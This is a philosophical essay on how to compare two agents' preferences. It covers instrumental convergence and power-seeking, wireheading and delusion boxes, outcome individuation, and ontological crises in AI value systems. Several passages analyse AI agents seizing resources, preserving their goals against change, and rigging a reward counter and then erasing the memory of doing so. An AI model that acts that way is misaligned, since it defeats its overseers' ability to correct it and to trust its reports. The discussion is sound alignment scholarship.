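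### Identical programs with different aims

Two machines in a warehouse with identical source code, both programmed to gain resources, will rank some outcomes in opposite ways, like the copies that each count only their own paperclips. Each machine pushes towards worlds in which it has the wire itself. If optimising a utility function means pushing towards worlds that the function scores higher, the two machines optimise different functions.

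A natural response is that the code contains something like the word "me", which refers to whichever machine is running it. The code then defines a function u(w, i), where w is a world and i is the machine running the code. This gives a utility function on worlds only once we specify i. On this account, the two machines, like the two kings, share one function but evaluate it with different values of i.

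Two agents can have identical code and different aims, even if the code has no term for the agent itself. If each learns to maximise a reward signal, each optimises its own signal, and the two signals are physically separate. Gleave and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues propose distances between reward functions, but these distances don't reflect the difference in aims. Two robots with the same reward function are at distance 0, whether they work in separate buildings or compete for a single charger.

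Should we say that the two machines share a preference? If we want to predict what either will do with a given set of inputs, it is simplest to say that they do, for the reason Lewis gives in the case of Heimson and Hume. If we want to know whether they will fight over the wire, we have to look at how each ranks worlds. A designer who wanted copies to cooperate could give them an agent-neutral goal, such as having as much wire as possible in the warehouse, no matter which machine holds it. (Whether two programs with different code are equivalent is a harder question.)

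### Different final goals, the same means

The human and the maximiser don't have the same u(w, i), but both want the coil. Some writers expect this of almost any pair of intelligent agents. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that, whatever its final goal, an intelligent agent will probably want to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help with most goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues made a similar argument about power, by which they meant having more options.

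Suppose an agent can either sell its coil, which leads to one end state, a, or keep it, which lets the agent choose later among three others, b, c and d. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we treat its utilities for the four end states as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each end state then has a one in four chance of being the best. Keeping the coil is better whenever the best is b, c or d, so the probability that it is better is three in four. If keeping the coil leaves n end states open instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1).

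Two agents whose utilities we draw separately can often agree about means even though they rarely agree about ends. The probability that both want to keep their coils is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, but the probability that they rank all four end states in the same order is only 1/24. Even among pairs that both want to keep their coils, two thirds have different favourite end states.

The result depends on the agent being able to choose later. If keeping the coil instead led to b, c or d at random, with equal probability, the agent would compare a with the average of the other three. Keeping the coil would then be better only half the time, if the distribution is symmetric. The advantage also disappears if the agent values b, c and d equally, because it then gains nothing by choosing among them. Any drawback to keeping the coil would also reduce the advantage.

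### Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses the same method to ask how much instrumental convergence there is, and finds much less than Bostrom claimed. Gallow considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose utility for each world is drawn independently at random from a distribution that is symmetric around a common average. In any one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is to acquire resources.

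One of Gallow's objections is to Bostrom's step from the claim that certain things would help with most goals to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad also separates these claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing something means giving up other things. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to collect resources would delay the milk.

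Gallow does find three biases that hold even when goals are random:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance.
- In many simple cases, Sia is more likely to keep its present goals than to change them.
- Sia is more likely to choose options that lead to further choices.

The third is the effect in the coil example. In Gallow's version, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. Sia will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is worth taking only if Sia prefers it to every later one.

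The second bias works similarly. Suppose Sia can keep its goals and later choose between a and b, or accept new goals that will make it choose a. Sia might care about which goals it ends up with, so there are three outcomes: a with the old goals, b with the old goals, and a with the new ones. Two of the three require keeping the old goals. Gallow says only that Sia is more likely than not to keep them, but the probability is two in three if all three utilities come from the same distribution.

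However, a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival or wealth. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia with random goals that settles on a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance, and new technology may well leave more. Even where a bias exists, it may be small. For example, someone who names a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

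Gallow's results convincingly show what we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. But treating utilities as independent across worlds is a strong assumption. An agent that wants more paperclips assigns similar utilities to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, and wire is useful to it in most situations. Gallow allows that training an agent for a task might make some goals far more likely than others, but sets this aside. If we know two agents' goals, as we do with the human and the maximiser, we can check whether both need wire.

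Later work has questioned even the bias towards keeping one's goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal to pursue. Gallow's calculation addresses a different question, which is which option is better by the utilities the agent has when it chooses. An agent that compares its options this way will often keep its goals, even if dropping them wouldn't be irrational.

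Rob Bensinger defends convergence without assuming anything about random goals. He imagines picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological aim, such as inventing a fast-running computer emulation of a whole human brain. He expects that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, so he thinks the danger is in the plans and doesn't depend on which agent makes them. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* disputes this because an actual agent doesn't pick its plans at random. The plan it settles on depends on how it searches and what else it cares about, so two agents with the same ambitious aim could differ over whether to seize anything.

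It is also unclear what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of this. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, we have to ask how likely it would otherwise have been. Getting a second coil promotes the maximiser's goal if the wire would otherwise go to the hospital, but perhaps not if a rival maximiser would have bent it just as well.

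### Wanting resources for oneself

Two agents that each want a coil may have many preferences in common or almost none. One test is whether either would give up the coil if the other could put it to better use.

Two maximisers that count every paperclip each want the coil of wire only because they expect to make paperclips from it, so one will hand it over if the other has a better wire-bending machine. They could compete for a while if they misjudge each other's machines, but they have no lasting conflict. Two copies that each count only the paperclips they bend themselves would not give up the coil, however good the other's machine is. They conflict because they have the same u(w, i); if one of them wanted only to polish floors, the other could have the wire.

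The human and the maximiser share much less. Other things being equal, each prefers having the coil to not having it, but they would use it differently, and the preference depends on what they believe. Once someone repairs the hospital's generator, the human has no more use for the coil, but the maximiser can still use it.

Wanting resources for oneself can therefore be a shared preference in the sense that Francis and Charles share one, or in the more limited sense that two agents agree about a single comparison for different reasons. Neither sense requires the agents to have the same ranking of outcomes. Whether they conflict also depends on whether they can share the resource. Francis and Charles conflict because only one king can hold Milan, whereas two people who each want to be warm can sit by the same fire.

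## Preferences about mental states and about knowledge

Someone who wants to be warm may want a fire to heat her body, or may only want to feel warm. A drug that made her feel warm while her temperature fell would satisfy only the second desire. Two people in a cold house could both say they want to be warm and still disagree about whether to take the drug.

A feeling or a belief can enter a preference in at least four ways, which are easy to confuse. The table shows what would happen in each case if a woman felt cold and a drug stopped the feeling.

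| How feeling cold enters | Example | After the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The preference is about it | She wants not to feel cold | She has what she wanted |
| It causes the preference | Feeling cold makes her prefer soup to salad | She may come to prefer salad, but she hasn't got the soup she wanted |
| The preference is conditional on it | She wants a blanket tonight if she feels cold then | The condition fails, so nothing satisfies or frustrates the want |
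| The preference is a verdict on what to do in it | She thinks that a lost hiker who feels cold should keep moving | Her verdict stays the same |

A preference about feeling cold ranks feeling cold against not feeling cold. A woman with a conditional preference might instead rank a blanket above no blanket in outcomes where she feels cold and be indifferent in outcomes where she doesn't, which leaves open whether feeling cold is itself bad. If feeling cold only causes her preference between soup and salad, the feeling need not appear in the outcomes she ranks. The philosopher John Broome insists on this difference between a preference's cause and its object. A verdict on feeling cold applies to anyone who feels cold, so a person who is warm can give it.

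Some desires are conditional on the person still having them later. Most people who want coffee tomorrow morning want it only if they still want it then. But someone giving up cigarettes wants not to smoke tomorrow even if she has changed her mind by then. The University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being*, a summary of a talk, uses this distinction to ask whether fulfilling an unconditional desire like the smoker's benefits a person who no longer has it. H. E. Baber thinks it does, but the talk argues that it doesn't.

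### The experience machine

The best-known attempt to separate wanting something to be true from wanting to believe it is a thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). A person floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and while in the tank she doesn't know she is there. Nozick expects us to refuse to plug in for life. He says that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that we also want to be a certain sort of person and to have contact with a reality that people did not make.

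In ordinary life, wanting to write a novel and wanting to believe that one has written a novel lead to the same actions, because the usual way to get the belief is to write the novel. Suppose a novelist could finish her book and know it, finish it and then lose all memory of doing so, or never finish it but believe that she had. She ranks the forgotten book last and the other two outcomes equal if she wants only the belief, but ranks the unfinished book last if she wants only to write the book.

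Nozick returned to the subject in 1989 by describing a man who is proud of his art and happy in his family. His critics and friends only pretend to admire the work, his partner has affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Few of us would want such a life for our children. According to Nozick, the man is happy because he believes he is admired and loved, but he wants this to be true. Adding a feeling of being in touch with reality would not satisfy that desire, since the experience machine could supply the feeling too.

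A hedonist, who holds that only experiences matter, might reply that people refuse the tank because the thought of it is unpleasant, even though pleasant experience is all they want. Nozick points out that a lifetime of bliss would outweigh a few moments of distress. That shows only that refusing would be a mistake if the hedonist were right, and people do make mistakes. But the hedonist also has to say that nearly all parents are mistaken about what they want for their children, which is harder to believe.

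Nozick accepts that people have preferences about their experiences. He thinks most of us would choose a life in which happiness rises over one in which it falls, even if the totals were equal. For example, happiness levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five periods have the same total as those levels in reverse. A preference for the rising life is entirely about mental states, but adding up the happiness cannot represent it.

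### Agents that control their own inputs

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", something like an experience machine for artificial agents. As Bill Hibbard explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the box is a function d: O → O, where O is the set of possible observations. If the environment sends the observation o, an agent using the box receives d(o) instead.

Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent seeks reward, which it receives as part of its observations. It uses the box because it can then receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while its average without the box is below 1. An agent that seeks a goal as quickly as possible, and judges success by its observations, can use the box to observe success at once. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that tries to predict its observations will also use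 the box, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. The knowledge-seeking agent, however, looks for environments it knows nothing about and does not consistently choose the box. A fixed function can make different observations identical but cannot distinguish identical ones, so the agent never learns more with the box than without it.

Hibbard notes that these arguments by Ring and Orseau are formal but not complete proofs. He also objects that designers will want agents that do many different things, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent is a very special case, a point he repeats in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He proposes defining the utility function on the agent's model of the world. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then assigns utilities to what the model contains. For example, an agent looking after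 some dogs might have a utility function that depends on how the dogs in its model are faring. Playing itself a looped video of contented dogs would change what it saw, but it would gain no utility because its model would include the fact that it had set up the loop.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter make a similar point in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). ("Wireheading" is the usual word for an agent taking control of its own reward.) They split each state of the world into an inner state and a self-delusion, which is a function that alters the reward signal before the agent receives it. If utility is the reward received, the agent does best in states where the self-delusion fixes the reward at 1, but if utility depends only on the inner state, the agent has no incentive to delude itself. However, an agent that is unsure what its utility function is and uses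 rewards as evidence about it might tamper with that evidence to end up with a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

Hibbard's proposal might seem to make the agent care about its own model, and so about its own beliefs. To see why it need not, let s be the state of the world after an action a, o what the agent then observes and b′ what it then believes. Three agents could choose the action that maximises one of these:

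- **Reward on observations:** E[r(o) | a]
- **Utility of world states:** E[u(s) | a]
- **Utility of beliefs:** E[v(b′) | a]

All three agents calculate the average E with the beliefs they have before acting. The agent that values world states uses these beliefs to estimate how good each option is, but its later beliefs are not part of what makes an option good.

Suppose a maximiser has a counter that displays how many paperclips there are.

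| Action | Paperclips | Counter reading | Paperclips it later believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend the wire | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rig the counter | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rig the counter and erase the memory of doing so | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that values paperclips bends wire to make them. An agent that values a high reading on its paperclip counter rigs the counter, and doesn't care whether it remembers doing so. An agent that values believing there are many paperclips rigs the counter and then erases its memory of having done it, so that it will believe the reading.

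These differences can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a sealed crate holds 100 paperclips, and otherwise it is empty. The maximiser's estimate is 60. If it opens the crate, its estimate will rise to 100 with probability 0.6 or fall to 0 with probability 0.4, so on average it will still be 60. The same holds for any honest evidence if the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way. So if v(b′) is the number of paperclips the agent expects to exist, given its later beliefs, an agent that values the belief will make the same choices as one that values the paperclips until it finds a way to change its beliefs other than by evidence.

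### Wanting to know

Much of people's interest in knowledge is instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent maximising expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. In the earlier example of the human whose courier may lose the coil, sending it is worth 8 (an 80% chance of 10) and keeping it is worth 1. If a free phone call would reveal beforehand whether the courier will get through, the human could send the coil if it will arrive and keep it otherwise, which raises the expected value from 8 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2.

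People also care about news they can't act on. After a test for an untreatable disease, one patient may insist on getting her result immediately, while another asks her doctor not to tell her until she has symptoms. Ordinary expected utility theory can't represent these preferences, because it gives a gamble the same value regardless of when the uncertainty resolves. In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory that drops this restriction.

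In a simplified version, health has utility 1 and illness 0, and a patient who gives herself a probability x of being healthy assigns the value f(x) to living with that belief in the meantime. If x is 0.5, hearing the result now is worth the average of f(1) and f(0), and waiting is worth f(0.5). If f(x) = x², hearing now is worth 0.5 and waiting 0.25, so she asks for the result. If f(x) = √x, hearing now is worth 0.5 and waiting about 0.71, so she would rather not know yet. If f(x) = x, she doesn't mind either way. All three kinds of patient prefer health to illness, and their preferences differ only when the outcome includes when they find out.

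Unlike these patients, who care about knowledge because of what the news is about, a knowledge-seeking agent wants knowledge on any subject. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Jan Leike, compares two ways to define such an agent. An entropy-seeking agent maximises the expected value of −log ξ, where ξ is the probability the agent assigned in advance to what it then perceives. An information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain, the amount by which it expects to reduce its uncertainty about what kind of environment it is in.

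Suppose the agent can watch a tile that shows one of 1,024 patterns at random, or walk down a corridor that is equally likely to turn left or right. With logarithms to base 2, each look at the tile is worth 10 to an entropy-seeking agent and the corridor is worth 1. To an information-seeking agent that already knows the tile is random, the tile is worth 0 and the corridor 1. The entropy-seeking agent prefers surprising observations whether or not it learns anything from them. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, put a similar tile beside the starting square of a small grid. Two entropy-seeking agents stayed and watched it endlessly, while an information-seeking agent explored the grid normally.

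A preference can be about someone else's beliefs too. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1989) described psychological games, in which a player's payoff depends on what the players believe as well as on what they do. Suppose a host is deciding whether to throw a surprise party. The party is worth 1 − 2q to the host, where q is the probability the guest assigns to a party, and no party is worth 0. If the guest is sure there will be a party, the host prefers not to throw one, and if the guest is sure there won't be, the host prefers to throw it. The guest can be right about the host's plan, and the host content with it, only if the host decides as if by tossing a coin, which makes q 0.5. An ordinary decision made by one person, by contrast, always has a best option that doesn't require a coin toss.

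### How finely to describe an outcome

If an outcome can include who knows what, and when, it is hard to say what it should leave out. *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se* (Ferrante, 2008) examines two further examples from Amartya Sen. A guest prefers mangoes to apples but refuses to take the last mango from the basket, though he would be very pleased if someone forced it on him. At a garden party, he won't rush to the most comfortable chair, but he would be delighted if an imperious host assigned him to it.

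Sen calls sitting in the chair the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes how the guest came to sit there. The guest dislikes taking the best chair for himself. Concern for the other guests' comfort doesn't explain this, because everyone may end up in the same chairs either way.

Ferrante argues that even the comprehensive outcome can be too coarse if it only names the people in it. Sen might be glad for the 1998 Nobel laureate in economics to take the best chair but reluctant to take it himself, even though he is that laureate. A full description therefore has to mark which person is choosing, as Lewis's centred worlds do.

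Redescribing the outcomes makes sense of a polite guest's choices, but it can also excuse almost any choice, as Broome showed with the example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a cycle, which would violate transitivity. Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome (H_r) is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering (H_m), which would make him look like a coward. His ranking, from best to worst, is then H_r, Rome, mountaineering, H_m, which has no cycle.

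If any difference in the available options can make two outcomes count as different, no set of choices can violate transitivity. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, calls this the emptiness problem. One of Broome's remedies is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the fear of looking like a coward is not a good reason for a preference, H_r and H_m are the same outcome, and Maurice is being irrational. Alternatively, we can let Maurice treat H_r and H_m as different outcomes but require him to be indifferent between them.

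Broome aims this at a view he takes from David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks that no single preference is irrational, even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, but that some combinations of preferences are. Broome argues that this position is unstable because the consistency conditions exclude nothing without a rule about outcomes, and any such rule implies that some single preferences are irrational.

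James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate view by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice cares about looking like a coward, he should prefer H_r (staying home when the alternative is Rome) to mountaineering, and mountaineering to H_m (staying home when the alternative is mountaineering). No one could offer him a choice between H_r and mountaineering, because H_r exists only when the alternative is Rome, but he can still say which he would prefer. If he had just never noticed that his preferences formed a cycle, he can't excuse them by appealing to a concern about cowardice.

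Mamou replies with the example of a woman, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. She has no special feelings about staying at home, so she fails the test that Dreier set for Maurice, yet her choices seem just as reasonable. Dreier could ask her about Rome instead. Mamou thinks it is too much to ask people to check every such comparison before calling themselves rational. Even if that's right, someone comparing two agents' preferences has good reason to ask them these questions, however hypothetical.

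Broome's rule has a more serious drawback when one of the agents is a paperclip maximiser. Most people would say that the number of paperclips does not, by itself, make it rational to prefer one outcome to another. If they are right, the rule treats outcomes that differ only in that number as the same outcome, so it leaves out the maximiser's strongest preferences. The human and the maximiser would then agree about everything that the rule lets us describe.

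### When every policy maximises something

The emptiness problem becomes worse if an outcome can be a whole history, meaning everything the agent does and observes from start to finish. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which each action is one the policy allows at that point, and 0 to all other histories. An agent that follows the policy always gets 1, whatever the environment is like, and no other policy can do better. So every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function. Even a stone maximises expected utility if the function assigns 1 to histories in which it does nothing and 0 to all others.

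A function of this kind doesn't explain an agent's behavior, because we must already know what the agent would do in every situation to write the function down. It doesn't help us predict behavior either. If a machine has bent a hundred coils into paperclips, two such functions can both fit everything it has done, even though one assigns 1 to the histories in which it bends the next coil and the other assigns 1 to the histories in which it gives that coil to a hospital.

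It also means that no choice can count as a mistake. If faulty arithmetic sometimes makes the rival maximiser pick the worse of two plans, it would count as perfectly satisfying a preference for histories that contain exactly those errors. We could no longer say that it has the same preference as the original but sometimes chooses wrongly.

One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Francesco Guala, accepts that any preferences can be made to fit expected utility theory and uses the theory to organise what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires, not as a standard that the agent could fail. That may be enough to describe one agent, but comparing two is harder. If we can decide what counts as an outcome after seeing the agents' choices, we can make their preferences agree or disagree as we like.

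Defining outcomes only by the final state of the world, and not by how it came about, would exclude too many preferences. Many people prefer not to lie even when a lie would get them what they want and no one would find out. Nozick describes a "result machine" that would produce whatever result its user would have produced, and he suspects that people would refuse this machine too, because they want to live their lives themselves. Decision theory can represent such preferences. As the Stanford entry notes, the description of each of an act's possible outcomes can include the fact that the act involves lying, and can distinguish the agent's own lies from other people's.

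Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom 2: Technical Alignment Is Hard* (2025) considers an argument that an artificial agent with preferences about future outcomes and about other things would, as it reflected on them, end up keeping only those about future outcomes. Even if that is true, the agent could act on its other preferences before losing them.

A limit on the features that an outcome can include would keep preferences about how things happen from being empty. Ferrante warns that redescribing outcomes to save a rule after someone has broken it begs the question, so we should fix the features beforehand. They should also be few, and each should count in the same way wherever it occurs. The Stanford entry mentions a similar idea, that the content of someone's preferences depends on a trade-off between how well a description fits and how simple it is.

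Suppose the guest attends ten dinners and chooses between an apple and a mango at each. At five of the dinners, the mango is the last one. His choices can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, and a ranking of whole histories can fit any of them. A ranking without ties fits two patterns if it depends only on which fruit he eats, and four if it also depends on whether he takes the last mango. If he leaves the last mango at all five of those dinners and takes a mango at the other five, we have good evidence of a preference about manners, because he could easily have chosen in a way that no such preference would fit. If he left it at only three of the five, we would have to find another feature that distinguishes those three dinners from the other two, or conclude that he is inconsistent.

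If a preference is defined as a ranking that influences choices, the agent must also be able to detect the feature and must choose partly because of it. The polite guest notices that the mango is the last one, but the stone can't detect anything. A program that looks up each action in a table doesn't use the ranking that we invented to fit its actions.

Two guests who both prefer mangoes to apples can still differ if only one of them will take the last mango. In that case they rank comprehensive outcomes differently, because these include who did what and how. Two agents that each maximise the total number of paperclips don't differ in this way, because neither cares who made the paperclips or how.

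## When two agents describe the world in different concepts

Suppose Ruth ranks outcomes by what happens to people's souls. If a dying man can have either a priest's visit or one more comfortable day, she prefers the visit, because the priest may save his soul. Then she stops believing in souls. Both options are still possible, but her description of the world no longer includes the fact she used to choose between them.

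Her old ranking doesn't determine a new one. She might conclude that no outcome contains a saved soul and become indifferent between them. She might decide that she had cared about the peace of mind of the dying, in which case sending for the priest may still be better. Or she might keep sending for priests out of a loyalty she can't explain. A wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, *ontological crisis*, gives loss of faith as a clear human example of what happens when an agent changes its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe reality. The computer engineer Wei Dai thinks it is a mild example, because someone whose world contains God, herself, other people and inanimate matter can remove God and keep the other three, while losing the concept of a person would be much harder.

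The same difficulty arises between two agents. A nurse who never believed in souls ranks outcomes by how comfortable the patient is. To compare this ranking with Ruth's while she still believed, we need outcomes that both can rank, but the nurse can't distinguish a saved soul from a lost one. We could ask both about "a priest's visit", but Ruth's answer would depend on her beliefs about what priests can do as well as on her preference. The distances between reward functions don't help either, because they compare functions defined on the same states and actions.

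### Diamonds without atoms

The LessWrong tutorial *ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who want an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They know about atoms but not nuclei, and they define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. In the agent's model, each atom is a basic object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the atoms of type 6 whose list contains exactly four others of type 6.

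Then experiments reveal nuclear and quantum effects. If the agent can only consider universes made of basic atoms, it will look for one that produces the same results. The simplest may contain an enormous computer, built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer.

Letting the agent consider other universes doesn't solve the problem if its utility function returns 0 for any universe without basic carbon atoms. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in such a universe. If an action would produce n units of diamond in a universe with basic carbon atoms, its expected utility is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × n = 0.001n. The factor of 0.001 is the same for every action, so the agent chooses exactly as if it were certain that basic carbon atoms exist.

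We would like the agent to conclude that carbon atoms were atoms with six protons all along, and to carry on making diamonds. The tutorial calls this rebinding the utility function. It takes more than looking up the right definition. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Suppose one diamond maximiser decides that carbon-14 counts and another decides that it doesn't. If each can have either 100 units of ordinary diamond or 120 units of which 40 are carbon-14, the first takes the 120, and the second, which values that option at only 80, takes the 100.

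Before the discovery, both agents would have taken the 120, and no question in their old concepts could have revealed a difference between them. Whether they had the same preference at that point depends on whether an agent's preference includes how it would revise its concepts. The tutorial compares them to people who divide the world into persons and things and then discover chimpanzees. A better definition of "person" would not be enough to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, because that also depends on many other things people value.

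The agent could ask its programmers what they meant, but it will have trouble identifying them if it models programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms, because real carbon atoms are made of smaller particles.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives an explicit procedure for carrying a utility function from an old ontology to a new one. He represents the old ontology as a model O₀ and the new one as a model O₁, each with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

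A map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state s is then its expected utility after translation:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U₀(t).

If φ gives a new state a 0.7 probability of matching an old state worth 1 and a 0.3 probability of matching an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Suppose we start from a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold if we start from the old model, and the two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which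 is 0 if the distributions P and Q are identical and grows as Q becomes a worse guide to P. He picks the two maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(His printed formula has an extra map in each term for observations, which doesn't fit his description of the method.)

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs of a search program, φ matched each end with the same end and each place next to an end with its counterpart. It matched the middle place with the two old inner places, with a probability of about one half each. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

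The same map works less neatly for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the new second place would be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5. That is a sensible compromise, but the old goal did not allow for partial satisfaction.

De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states don't matter. This can produce a tie between maps. Suppose an agent believes that a spirit lives in a coil of wire and is always either content or upset. Pressing a button changes the spirit's mood, waiting leaves it as it is, and the coil looks the same either way. The agent wants the spirit to be content. It then learns that there is no spirit, only a current that flows clockwise or anticlockwise. The button reverses the current, waiting leaves it as it is, and the coil still looks the same either way.

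| | Clockwise matches content | Clockwise matches upset |
|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's measure of misfit | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of a clockwise current | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of an anticlockwise current | 0 | 1 |

Both maps fit perfectly, but they give opposite rankings. If an engineer wants the current to flow clockwise, she shares the preference of the believer in the spirit under one map and has the opposite preference under the other. A map that matched each direction with each mood half the time would make the agent indifferent, but it fits worse, with a misfit of about 5.5, because it can't be used to predict what the button does.

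Any observable difference between the moods would break the tie. Suppose the agent expected the coil to hum 90% of the time when the spirit is content and 20% of the time when it is upset, and the new model predicts a hum 90% of the time for a clockwise current and 20% for an anticlockwise one. Matching clockwise with content would still give a misfit of 0, but the opposite map would give about 5.0. Actions can also break a tie. Even a blind agent could tell the ends of the corridor apart, because moving left has no effect at the left end.

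The method also assumes that both models have the same actions and observations. This is reasonable when one agent revises its model of the world, but a human with eyes and hands shares neither actions nor observations with a maximiser that has a camera and a wire-bending arm. De Blanc leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change.

### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that people's values are mostly about latent variables in their own models of the world. A latent variable is something that a model contains but the agent doesn't observe directly. Trees, molecules and other people's happiness are latent variables, because we infer them from what we see and hear.

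Nozick's experience machine suggests that people care about how things really are, not just about what they believe. But they care about the world as their own models describe it, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

These two facts are hard to reconcile when the model is wrong. If a person wants ghosts to be happy but there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as getting what she wants. Wentworth therefore asks what the latent variables in a person's model correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means. Without an answer, a machine trying to help her may predict badly if it uses her model, but the things she values may be undefined in its own.

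Showing her outcomes and asking her to rank them doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody can inspect a whole world. In Wentworth's example, a machine shows someone pictures from different worlds, one of which contains a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, she ranks that world as highly as the others. The machine may conclude that she minds mass graves only if they appear in the news. An observer could find that she ranks every set of pictures the same way as someone who really does mind only the graves in the news.

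One could respond that latent variables are only a convenience. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that investigators name the factors they find and then treat them as real. For Everitt, "verbal ability" is shorthand for correlations among certain tests. But a father who wants his daughter to have more verbal ability would not be satisfied if someone altered her test scores. Wentworth thinks that at least some latent variables correspond to something in the world. Examining one tree tells us about other trees, and an alien with very different concepts could discover this too.

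Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agrees with Wentworth about the problem but objects to solving it by finding the best correspondence from outside. He argues that a person has preferences about how her values should be carried into a new ontology, and that a machine should learn which way she would endorse on reflection. The example of the spirit in the coil supports his view. If the agent wanted the spirit to be content because spirits can suffer, it has no reason to care which way a current flows, however closely the current's direction corresponds to the spirit's contentment.

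### Natural latents

Translation would be much easier if different learners tended to find the same latent variables. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation. Take two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is natural if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

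Suppose a factory makes each batch of coils entirely from copper or entirely from steel, and every coil gets its own random scratches. The metal is a natural latent for two coils from the same batch. We can identify the metal from either coil, and once we know it, we can learn nothing about one coil from the scratches on the other.

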